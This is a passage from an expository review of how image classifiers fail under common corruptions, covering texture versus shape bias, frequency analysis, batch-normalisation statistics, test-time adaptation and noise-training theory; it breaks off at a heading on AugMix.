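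Recent studies still use the mCE but tend to report additional results. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports it for four sets of corrupted pictures, including one with ten corruptions that are not in ImageNet-C and another whose corruptions take the three-dimensional scene into account. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 models on clean accuracy, random perturbations, adversarial attacks, the gap between training and test performance, and training time. Comparing models on all these measures keeps a training method from looking good merely because its inventors chose a favourable one. The random perturbations stay close to the original picture, so the results are only weak evidence of how models handle heavy fog.

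*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) distinguishes more kinds of failure. It tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on 49 types of corruption. It reports the mCE, the worst single drop and the rate of severe failures, and recommends the last two for judging the risk of using a model. Because these models can answer some questions from the wording alone, it also measures how much of the benefit of seeing the picture is lost to corruption. The rankings differ between measures. Qwen models, which are accurate on clean pictures, tend to have a low mCE, but InternVL3.5 does better when the loss is measured relative to what each model gained from the clean picture.

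## Which input features does a clean-trained model depend on?

To find out which parts of a picture a model uses, researchers change one kind of visual cue at a time and record how the model's answers change. An error rate on foggy pictures measures only how much accuracy the model loses in fog.

Training adjusts a network to reduce its error on the training examples, so the network can come to depend on any cue that predicts the label there, even one that a corruption could easily destroy. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) says that perhaps the simplest explanation of fragile models is that there is no reason to expect ordinary training to make them robust. It gives an example from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), in which images of handwritten digits contain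 one special pixel whose position reveals the digit. A network that relies on this pixel does extremely well on test digits that also have it and poorly on digits without it.

The network could also have learned the shapes of the digits, but this would hardly have reduced its loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is already close to zero once the pixel alone pushes that probability close to 1. Jacobsen and colleagues identify cross-entropy as one reason why networks ignore changes that matter to the task.

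The pixel is a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change. An ordinary test set cannot reveal that a model relies on the pixel, because the test images contain it too. Photographs have no single pixel that predicts the label, so it takes experiments to show whether clean-trained networks rely on anything comparable.

### Texture against shape

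A clean-trained model may depend on texture, a surface pattern such as fur that looks much the same across a region. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared 97 people with the convolutional networks (CNNs) AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 16 everyday categories from the group's earlier studies. CNNs slide small filters across a picture and combine the results layer by layer.

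The networks recognised far fewer objects than people did when the objects appeared as black silhouettes, and the gap was wider for drawings of their edges. Both kinds of picture keep the shape and remove nearly all the texture. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have done worse simply because silhouettes and line drawings differ from their training images.

The researchers therefore made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture point to different categories. They used style transfer to combine pairs of pictures, such as a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin. The method adjusts a new picture until an image network's responses match the cat photograph in layout and the elephant skin in overall feature statistics. The result is a cat covered in elephant skin. All four networks classified the source pictures correctly. Observers were told to click on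 the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer, so the instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

When people chose one of the two categories, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue. The researchers note that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks.

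Texture may be enough to classify ImageNet pictures. The study also tested BagNet-9, a network that can examine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so cannot learn how distant parts fit together. Its five highest-scoring answers included the correct label for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. The researchers question why a CNN should learn much else if textures are sufficient.

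The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting to make texture useless for classification. A BagNet-9 reached only 10.0% accuracy on these stylised pictures, even when trained on them. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified images by shape 81% of the time in the conflict test, so the architecture itself does not force a reliance on texture. It also beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on every distortion tested except blur, without having trained on any of them. Blur may have been the exception because paintings contain a lot of sharp detail.

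Training on stylised pictures alone reduced clean accuracy from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on stylised and ordinary pictures together kept it at 74.6%, lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 69.3 and improved performance on 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this robustness to the network's greater use of shape. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tested that explanation and rejected it, concluding that stylising is strong augmentation that encourages robust features of any kind, and that the preference for shape is mostly a by-product. The gains from stylised training are therefore weak evidence that a preference for texture makes clean-trained networks fragile.

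### Later tests of the texture claim

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the conflict pictures. Their answers scored 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People may therefore prefer shape partly because they could not make out the textures.

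Kim and colleagues also object to reporting only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same ratio as one that scores 80% and 20%, although the second makes far more use of both. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet label, they named the shape in only 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%, so the published ratios describe a minority of the networks' unrestricted answers. Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate pictures and scores each by how high the correct label ranks among all the labels.

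A network's preference when cues conflict also doesn't measure how much it relies on each cue in ordinary photographs. In the conflict pictures, texture fills the background as well as the object, which may be enough to change the network's choice. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time. Cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also broke up the shapes of parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges weakened texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that each network and a group of 20 people retained.

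| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network. The last two are vision transformers (ViTs), which divide a picture into patches and relate every patch to every other. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ only in their training, so the architecture doesn't fix this dependence either. The researchers acknowledge that some modern training uses alterations similar to the shuffled grid,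 such as blanking out patches, which may inflate the results of networks trained this way.

The same tests gave different results on other kinds of images. For ResNet-50s trained on medical images, performance dropped most when colour was removed. Those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than the others, as the shortcut explanation would predict, since fields and residential areas look like textures from above.

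Comparing the columns of the table is harder than comparing the rows. Shuffling 36 pieces may destroy more of the information that separates a cat from a dog than smoothing does, and then even a network that relied equally on both cues would lose more accuracy to shuffling. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to equalise the damage. They describe each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculate

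J = (scatter between categories) / (scatter within categories),

which is large when the categories are easy to tell apart. The damage done by a transformation is then 1 − J(transformed) / J(clean), so zero means that the categories are as easy to separate as before.

When the transformations were matched for damage, all five convolutional networks that Jiang and colleagues tested lost more accuracy to Gaussian blur, which weakens texture, than to warping, which disrupts shape. Jiang and colleagues take this as support for the original texture claim. However, they also changed the transformations, replacing the shuffled grid with warping and the edge-preserving filter with blur. In their pilot study, before any matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy to blur than to warping. The new transformations may therefore explain as much of the reversal as the matching does.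 Blur also weakens texture less selectively than the edge-preserving filter. By Burgert and colleagues' measure, blur preserved 66% of the shape information, while the filter preserved 80%.

Although their conclusions differ, both studies found that convolutional networks perform much worse when small-scale detail changes. Burgert and colleagues also found that overall arrangement matters much less. Whether the small-scale detail is "texture" or "local shape" depends partly on how the terms are defined; the edge of a whisker, for example, could be called either.

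### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency describes the scale of detail in a picture. Any digital picture is a sum of striped patterns, or waves, of different widths, directions and strengths. Wide stripes have a low frequency and make up gradual changes, such as the shift from bright sky to dark ground. Narrow stripes have a high frequency and make up changes from one pixel to the next, as in fur, sharp edges and film grain. A Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave a picture contains. An experimenter can then filter the picture by deleting some of the waves and adding the rest back together. A low-pass filter keeps the wide stripes, and a high-pass filter keeps the narrow ones.

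To find out which frequencies contain useful information, Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures passed through extreme filters. Accuracy was above 30% when only low frequencies were left and the pictures looked like simple blobs of colour. It was above 50% when only high frequencies were left, though people could see almost nothing in those pictures and the researchers had to rescale the pixel values to print them.

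The second result makes the shortcut explanation more plausible for photographs, because it shows that they contain faint patterns that predict the label well. It does not show that an ordinary network uses these patterns, since the networks in this experiment had only these patterns to learn from. Yin and colleagues suspect that the patterns are linked to the imperceptible features behind adversarial examples.

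### The Fourier heat map

To test networks trained on whole pictures, Yin and colleagues add one wave at a time. Let x be a test picture and U_ij a wave with the frequency and direction given by the coordinates i and j, scaled so that its size is 1. (Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.) The altered picture is

x + r · v · U_ij,

where v sets the strength of the wave and r is +1 or −1 at random. The experimenter adds this wave to many test pictures, records the network's error rate, and repeats the procedure with the same v for every other wave. Plotting the error rates on a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the centre, gives the Fourier heat map.

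For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they set v to 4, which changes a typical pixel in a 32-by-32 image by about an eighth of the full range. They compared the same network trained in three ways: on clean images, with Gaussian noise, and adversarially. The clean-trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest.

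A second test used random noise restricted to a band of frequencies. The clean-trained network's error rate was less than half that of the other two networks when the noise was only in the lowest frequencies, but it did much worse than them on high-frequency noise.

The heat map for a clean-trained ImageNet network looks similar. Some single waves push the network's accuracy below 10%, although a person can still tell what the picture shows.

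### Gains at high frequencies and losses at low ones

Ford and colleagues had found that training on noise or adversarial perturbations helped with some corruptions and hurt with others, and the heat maps offered an explanation. Adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% on the most severe contrast change and from 76.6% to 44.2% on the most severe fog. Training on Gaussian noise reduced accuracy on the same fog to 38.0%.

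Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean picture from its corrupted copy and calculated the frequencies of the difference. Added noise has a larger share of high frequencies than natural pictures do, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies. Blur mainly removes high frequencies. The next table gives their networks' percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities. AutoAugment, in the last column, is a published augmentation recipe that combines many image transformations.

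| | Clean-trained | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

The clean-trained network's average on contrast is lower here than Ford and colleagues' figure for the most severe contrast change alone, so the two studies must have used different networks or pictures. The changes go in the same direction in both studies.

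Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, but natural images are much stronger at low frequencies than at high ones. The noise therefore hides fine detail but leaves the broad pattern visible. A network trained on noisy images learns to ignore the detail and rely on the broad pattern, which fog and contrast changes alter.

To check this account, Yin and colleagues controlled which frequencies reached the network. A network trained behind a low-pass filter was more accurate than the clean-trained network on shot noise (74.5% vs. 67.7%) and Gaussian blur (89.3% vs. 72.7%), but less accurate on fog (81.9% vs. 90.0%). A network behind a high-pass filter lost 14 points on shot noise and only two on fog. These results are stronger evidence than the heat maps alone because the researchers imposed the frequency bias themselves and saw the predicted pattern.

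Adversarial training improved average accuracy over the 15 corruptions but worsened the mCE to 108, compared with 100 for the clean-trained network, which is the reference. The clean-trained network makes few errors on bright or foggy pictures, so extra errors there raise the mCE a lot. On brightness, the adversarially trained network's corruption error is about 255%.

The drop in accuracy at low frequencies may depend on the kind of adversarial training. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* reports that adversarial training with a limit on the perturbation's total size across all pixels beat standard training on every type of corruption. In the same comparison, training with Gaussian noise reduced accuracy on weather and digital corruptions.

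AutoAugment avoided most of the trade-off, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, which overlap with the test corruptions. It did better than clean training on every corruption except pixelation. Its designers had tuned it only for clean accuracy, so they could not have fitted it to the corruptions. But its heat map still shows that the network is less robust than the clean-trained one at some frequencies.

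### A failed prediction about fog

Frequency does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog, giving each wave a random strength whose typical size matched the effect of real fog. This training reduced accuracy at every severity of fog, from 96.06% to 90.90% at the mildest and from 74.29% to 46.26% at the most severe. It did make the network more robust to single low-frequency waves, as intended.

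Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much information, but not low ones, because natural images have most of their content at low frequencies. Another likely reason is that a frequency spectrum gives the strength of each wave but not how the waves line up. Waves with the same strengths as those in fog but random signs produce irregular blotches instead of a smooth pale layer.

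Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, had more success with ordinary contrast changes in training. They used these to train one network for robustness to low-frequency corruptions, and used noise, blur and a penalty on uneven responses in the first layer to train another for high-frequency ones. Averaging the two networks' predictions gave better results on both clean and corrupted pictures. Knowing a corruption's frequencies therefore helped in choosing the training, though the fog-noise experiment shows that training chosen this way does not always work.

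### What a probe can establish

A heat map can show that the added wave caused a rise in the error rate, because the picture and the network stay the same. But the rise doesn't show that the network normally gets useful information from that frequency, since unfamiliar stripes could also disrupt its processing of other frequencies. Filtering out a frequency tests more directly whether the network needs it, although the filtered picture is unfamiliar too. Training on filtered pictures solves that problem, but it produces a different network from the one being studied.

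These methods measure only what affects a network's answer, not everything the network represents. As Jiang and colleagues point out, a network that answers according to texture may still encode shape in its hidden layers.

Averages over all categories can also hide shortcuts that apply to only one category. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) looks for these by keeping only the frequencies that matter most to a category, as little as 1% of the total. If a network still recognises container ships from these frequencies, and also gives that label to many other pictures, the frequencies alone are enough to trigger the label. Most of the networks in the study had such a shortcut for container ships. Training with stylised pictures removes texture as a cue, but a network trained this way still had shortcuts for Siamese cats, oxen and golden retrievers. *Do ImageNet-trained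 models learn shortcuts?* (2025) uses a faster method to search for shortcuts in networks trained on the full ImageNet, looking for sets of about 5% of the frequencies.

### Newer architectures

The vision transformers in Jiang and colleagues' study generally retained more accuracy than the convolutional networks when texture or shape was weakened. Under blur at the pilot settings, the transformers kept an average of 83.6% of their clean accuracy and the convolutional networks kept 68.3%. The training also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. In Burgert and colleagues' results, a plain ViT and a ResNet-50 with modern training perform almost equally when local shape is disrupted.

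In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a frequency trade-off in vision transformers trained on unlabelled images. They used low-resolution images, which lack fine detail, for the first three quarters of training and full-resolution images for the rest. Compared with standard training, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 55.2% on low-contrast images and from 47.1% to 48.2% in fog, but fell from 32.1% to 29.6% on Gaussian noise. The average over all corruptions hardly changed. The pattern fits a shift towards high-frequency features, though differences this small could be partly due to the choice of random seed.

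In another experiment, they added Gaussian noise to one random square of each training picture. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 21.7% to 48.7%, and accuracy on fog and contrast rose by about two points each. Accuracy fell slightly only on snow, pixelation and some kinds of blur. Training on noise therefore doesn't have to cause the heavy losses on fog and contrast that Yin and colleagues found. The network may have avoided those losses because most of each picture stayed clean, so it could still learn from fine detail.

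Heat maps are also still used for convolutional networks. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) applies them to compressed networks and finds that its training method makes the networks more stable on CIFAR-10. The method also improves accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures, but the paper leaves testing whether the frequency effect is the reason to future work.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) filters out the high or low frequencies of pictures shown to vision-language models and records the cutoff at which a model's answer changes. Both filters changed answers, and the original answer's lead over the alternatives began shrinking gradually well before the answer changed. The cutoffs do not show which frequencies matter more, because a low cutoff removes most of the picture with one filter and very little with the other.

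The wording of the prompt can matter too. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) uses a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight each patch of the picture receives, to calculate which frequencies pass through to the answer. The result changed with the text of the prompt. For such a model, a heat map made with one prompt may not hold for another, even with the same pictures and network.

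## Where inside the network does a corrupted input cause the failure?

A corruption can hide the features a network relies on, or it can leave them intact but shift the signals inside the network. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers compare the network's internal signals for clean and corrupted images, or correct the signals and measure how much accuracy returns.

### Batch normalisation

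ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks use batch normalisation, a step that keeps internal signals in a standard range. Each filter in such a network produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that gives the filter's response at each position in the picture. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean response μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, so a response z becomes

(z − μ) / σ.

The network then rescales the result with two numbers it learned in training. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of pictures. The finished network instead uses stored values, averaged over the training data, so its answer for one picture doesn't depend on the others in the batch. These stored values can be wrong for corrupted test pictures.

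Suppose a filter responds to differences between neighbouring pixels, and its responses to clean pictures have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. A strong edge with a response of 10 is normalized to (10 − 2)/4 = 2. Halving the contrast halves the edge's response to 5, the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 2. If the network still uses the stored clean mean and standard deviation, the edge is normalized to (5 − 2)/4 = 0.75. A next layer that reacts only to values above 1 then misses the edge, although its response is still just as strong relative to the filter's other responses. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation on low-contrast pictures restores the clean value, (5 − 1)/2 = 2.

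Noise is harder to correct. If it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3 to every response, the mean stays at 2 and the overall standard deviation rises to 5. Using the recomputed mean and standard deviation, the edge becomes 1.6 on average, with a random error of about 0.6. Recomputing can therefore correct a shift or a change of scale that affects a whole feature map, but not errors that differ from point to point.

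### Recomputing the stored statistics

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) measured how much accuracy a network recovers on ImageNet-C after recomputing its stored means and variances from corrupted pictures. They used no labels and left all the weights unchanged. They computed the new values either from all 50,000 pictures with the same corruption and severity or from batches of eight.

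A small batch gives an unreliable estimate, so the method can blend the new mean μ_t with the stored mean μ_s:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_s + n/(N + n) · μ_t.

Here n is the number of test pictures, and N is the number of pictures the stored mean counts as. With N = 16 and eight test pictures, for example, the stored mean gets two thirds of the weight. The variances are combined the same way.

Re-estimating the batch normalization statistics from eight pictures lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 65.0, and using all 50,000 lowered it to 62.2. Even a single picture, which provides many positions to average over, lowered it to 71.4. Every family of networks among the 25 tested improved, typically by about ten points. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, also found large gains on several datasets after re-estimating the statistics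 from about 32 pictures.

Recomputing the statistics only shifts and rescales feature maps, so it cannot add information that the network failed to extract. The recovered accuracy must therefore come from features that survived the corruption. Part of the fragility that ImageNet-C measures in these networks came from mismatched statistics, which can be corrected, rather than from what the filters had learned to detect.

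Changed means and variances explain less of the accuracy loss than Schneider and colleagues suggest when they write that these changes can "mostly" explain it. Corruption lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 37 points, and recomputing the statistics restored 11.5 of them, just under a third. The rest of the loss could come from fragile features, destroyed information, or internal changes that a mean and a variance don't capture. Schneider and colleagues also found that a network's error rises with the distance between the stored and recomputed statistics, which was largest in early and late layers that reduce the image's resolution. But a stronger corruption could increase both the distance and the error without the distance causing the error.

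The correction also helps explain why some kinds of training improve robustness. Without the correction, a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures had an mCE 7.4 points lower than an ordinary one. When both networks used recomputed statistics, the gap shrank to 2.7 points, so the correction provides much of the same benefit as stylised training. The gap for AugMix hardly changed (11.4 points before the correction and 11.2 after), which suggests that AugMix improves something else.

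A lack of improvement is harder to interpret. Recomputing the statistics helped ResNet-50 little on two sets of unaltered photographs. Its error stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A and fell only from 78.2% to 76.0% on ObjectNet. Schneider and colleagues infer that the main problem there is the features. However, when they shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, the correction lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Error on the same kinds of corrupted picture had fallen greatly when they were sorted by corruption, so the useful features were present. One set of statistics cannot fit many different corruptions at once, and the same could be true of ObjectNet's varied photographs.

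### Networks without batch normalisation

Schneider and colleagues also trained networks that store no such statistics, using either group normalisation or Fixup. Group normalisation computes means and variances afresh for each image, over groups of feature maps. Fixup uses no normalisation and relies on carefully chosen initial weights. The table gives the mCE of each version.

| | Batch normalisation, stored statistics | Batch normalisation, recomputed statistics | Group normalisation | Fixup |
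|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 62.2 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 59.1 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 58.0 | 65.4 | 67.6 |

Networks without stored statistics do slightly better than networks with outdated statistics, but seven to ten points worse than networks with recomputed statistics. Batch normalisation is therefore not the root cause of the fragility. Schneider and colleagues suspect, without having tested it, that corruption also shifts the signals in networks without stored statistics, but that the effect is spread through the weights, where it is harder to correct.

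Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, which also computes its statistics from each input. They have no stored averages to replace, so the size of the mismatch in ResNet-50 is weak evidence about them. Batch normalisation does not always lead to a large mismatch either. In a ResNeXt network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, recomputing the statistics lowered the mCE only from 51.7 to 51.6, and in a larger version it made the mCE slightly worse.

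### Comparing clean and corrupted pictures layer by layer

Researchers can also give a frozen network a clean picture and its corrupted copy, and compare the activations (the numbers that each layer produces). In *Suppress and Diversify*, the researchers measure the change in a feature relative to the change in the picture. If z(x) is the feature for picture x and c(x) is the corrupted copy, the measure is

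D = ‖z(x) − z(c(x))‖ / ‖x − c(x)‖.

A feature is "γ-robust" if D is below a threshold γ. If fog changes the picture by 10 units and the feature by 2, then D = 2/10 = 0.2, so the feature is robust at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.1.

They applied this measure to a pretrained ResNet-18 at three depths. Under both Gaussian noise and fog, the share of robust features shrank from each depth to the next, most sharply at strict thresholds. The other ImageNet-C corruptions gave the same pattern. The failure may still begin in an early layer, because a change there carries through to all the later ones. A low D also doesn't show that a feature is useful, since a filter that gives the same response to every picture has a D of zero.

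To test whether stable features matter for accuracy, the researchers ranked the first-stage filters by average D and switched off either the more stable or the less stable half. They then trained a linear classifier on the remaining network's activations for clean pictures. Accuracy fell less under all 15 corruptions when the more stable half remained. However, a network that is less accurate on clean pictures has less accuracy to lose, so a smaller fall does not by itself prove that the features are better.

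Their training method gives more direct evidence. Early in training, it finds the filters that change least under added noise and contrast changes, replaces the others with flipped and shuffled copies of these, and then freezes the whole set. The network is not strictly clean-trained, because the method uses corrupted images to choose the filters. In the first stage of ResNet-18, the method raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 34.8%, and eight runs with different random seeds all reached at least 34.2%. Halfway through the network, it raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, and at the deepest position it lowered accuracy to 30.6%. The early layers seem the better place to intervene, even though robust features are scarcest in the late layers. Part of the loss at the deepest position may come from freezing filters before they had learned enough, since clean accuracy also fell there, from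 69.2% to 66.5%.

Distances like D count a simple change of scale as damage. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by calculating the similarity between every pair of pictures, once from their clean activations and once from their corrupted ones, and measuring how well the two sets of similarities match. A perfect match scores 1. If a corruption halved every activation in a layer, D could be large while CKA stayed at 1. But the next layer might still respond incorrectly, as in the contrast example, so a high CKA does not guarantee a correct answer.

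A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations while the network stays frozen, measures something closer to accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained probes on many layers of ResNet-50 and measured how much accuracy each lost on corrupted pictures. AugMix, Mixup and a modern training recipe all reduced the drop in the deep layers but hardly changed it in the first ten or so. They conclude that the early layers are the bottleneck. But a probe trained on clean activations can fail because of a shift in scale, so training a second probe on corrupted activations would help to show whether the information is still there.

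### Robustness over the course of training

If early layers limit robustness, they may have been more robust at some earlier point in training. Yang and colleagues, some of whom also wrote *Suppress and Diversify*, looked for such a point in ResNet-18. They calculated the CKA between clean and corrupted activations at successive stages of training, using corruption severities 3, 4 and 5. They also estimated how much information the two sets of activations share, for four types of corruption.

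In the first layers, both measures were highest early in training and then declined, and CKA declined more at higher severities. The deeper layers showed no such decline. High similarity early in training is not necessarily a strength, because a network that has learned little may give similar activations for any two pictures, including a clean one and a noisy one.

The researchers therefore froze the first layers early in training and let the rest continue. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 3.3 points, while their other method, resetting those layers to an earlier state, raised it by 3.9. Either method recovers only around a tenth of the accuracy lost to corruption. The benefit of freezing also varies between architectures. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, it lowered the mCE, averaged over four sets of corrupted pictures, by 10.8 points for a wide ResNet-50 but by only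 0.6 for MobileViT-S, which combines convolution with a transformer.

The gains are smaller for models already trained with augmentation. For a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, freezing improved the average mCE by 0.5 points and resetting improved it by 1.0, but resetting also lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 74.1%.

The paper's title claims that robustness "emerges early", but one experiment casts doubt on this. The researchers froze the first layers of ResNet-18 at different times, from epoch 0 to epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Freezing always beat ordinary training, but later freezing helped slightly less. According to their algorithm, freezing at epoch 0 leaves the first layers with their random starting weights, so the benefit there cannot come from robust features that emerged during training. A simpler explanation is that ordinary training makes the first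 layers more fragile, and freezing prevents it. The networks with frozen or reset layers also made fewer errors when the researchers added medium and high frequencies to the pictures, which would fit with them depending less on fine detail.

### Test-time adaptation

Recomputing the batch normalisation statistics is a simple form of test-time adaptation, which means adjusting a trained model with unlabelled test data before or while it predicts. Unlike augmentation, this method doesn't require developers to foresee the corruption, but it does require images with that corruption.

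*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also changes the weights. It trains a network both to name the object in a picture and to recognise whether the picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The two tasks share the network's early layers. A computer can turn any picture and record the angle, so the network can practise the second task on an unlabelled test picture. In the standard version, the network takes ten training steps on each test picture, names the object and then discards the changes, while in the online version it takes one step per picture and keeps them. Developers must include the rotation task in the original training, so they can't simply apply the method to an existing classifier.

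On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the online version was more than 24 percentage points more accurate than a fixed network on the three kinds of noise, and 38 points more accurate on pixelation. Its error on clean images stayed about the same. The networks used group normalisation, so these gains did not come from replacing stored statistics. On ImageNet-C, accuracy was still rising near the end of the 50,000 test images. Although the method uses no labels, Sun and colleagues write that it "behaves as if we were training on the test set".

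Adaptation can also change the picture instead of the classifier. *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trains an image generator to turn distorted pictures back into clean ones. The classifier then averages its predictions for the original picture and the edited versions. At severity 5 of ImageNet-C, accuracy rose from 18.7% to 34.2% for ResNet-50 and from 33.1% to 41.1% for Swin-T, a vision transformer. With eight edited versions, this took a quarter of a second per picture. Oh and colleagues note that methods that update the classifier can do badly when test data are mixed or arrive one picture at a time, and that the classifier may lose what it learned in training. Their method avoids these problems, but it relies on a generator that was trained on billions of web pictures and then trained to remove artificial distortions.

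Methods that change weights can recover more accuracy than recomputing the statistics alone. *Suppress and Diversify* compared eight adaptation methods at severity 5. Recomputing the statistics gave the lowest accuracy (31.5%), and the best method reached 42.2%. The paper's own training method improved the results of all eight by 0.4 to 3.2 points, so the original training still matters after adaptation.

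An adapted model's score no longer measures the original model's robustness, because the model has already adjusted to examples of the corruption. The score can also depend on how many test pictures there are and how they are mixed. Recomputing the statistics leaves the weights unchanged, so the score still gives evidence about the original features. But after test-time training, a good score may come from features that changed during the test.

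Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting scores without adaptation, with adaptation to eight images, and with adaptation to the full set. They argue that the usual score, measured without adaptation, underestimates robustness when the same corruption persists, as with dirt on a factory camera or a sandstorm around a car. That score is more realistic for a website whose users upload a mixture of dark, blurred and noisy photographs.

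## How far does training-time augmentation protect against new corruptions?

Training on distorted images usually makes a network more accurate on new corruptions, but the gain tends to be largest when the new corruption resembles one used in training. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) compared seven training methods on ImageNet-C and on a second set of corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. The methods' gains on the second set were between about an eighth and two thirds of their gains on ImageNet-C.

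### Why augmentation works

If a network trains on a photograph labelled "cat" and on a tilted copy with the same label, it can reduce its loss on both only by giving both the same answer. The transformation must leave the label correct, and it is not always obvious whether it does. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a colour change that can make a bird look like a different species.

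For small random noise, Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what such training amounts to. Write L for half the average squared error on clean data, x_i for the network's inputs (the pixels, in a picture), y_k for its outputs and η² for the variance of the noise added to each input. Training with noise then leads to the same network as training without noise to minimise

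L + (η²/2) · mean over x of Σ_k Σ_i (∂y_k/∂x_i)².

The derivative ∂y_k/∂x_i is the rate at which an output changes with an input, so the second term penalises sensitivity to the inputs. The result requires the noise to be small, have a mean of zero and be uncorrelated between inputs. It also assumes a large training set and a network flexible enough to fit the average correct output for every input. Bishop derives a similar penalty for a form of cross-entropy, with a different weight on each derivative.

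A network with one input and one output, y = wx, shows where the penalty comes from. If t is the correct output, the error on a clean input is ½(wx − t)². Adding zero-mean noise with variance η² to the input raises the average error to ½(wx − t)² + ½η²w². The extra term grows with the size of w, so training with noise favours a flatter function. In a nonlinear network, the noise also adds terms with second derivatives, but Bishop shows that these vanish at the best solution, to order η².

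If a network has small derivatives, its output changes little under any small change to the pixels, whether or not the change looks like noise. This is one reason to expect training with noise to give some protection against other corruptions. But fog changes pixels by large amounts and shifts neighbouring pixels together, so the formula gives little reason to expect protection against fog. The noise researchers use in practice is also often too strong for the formula to apply.

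### AugMix, step by step

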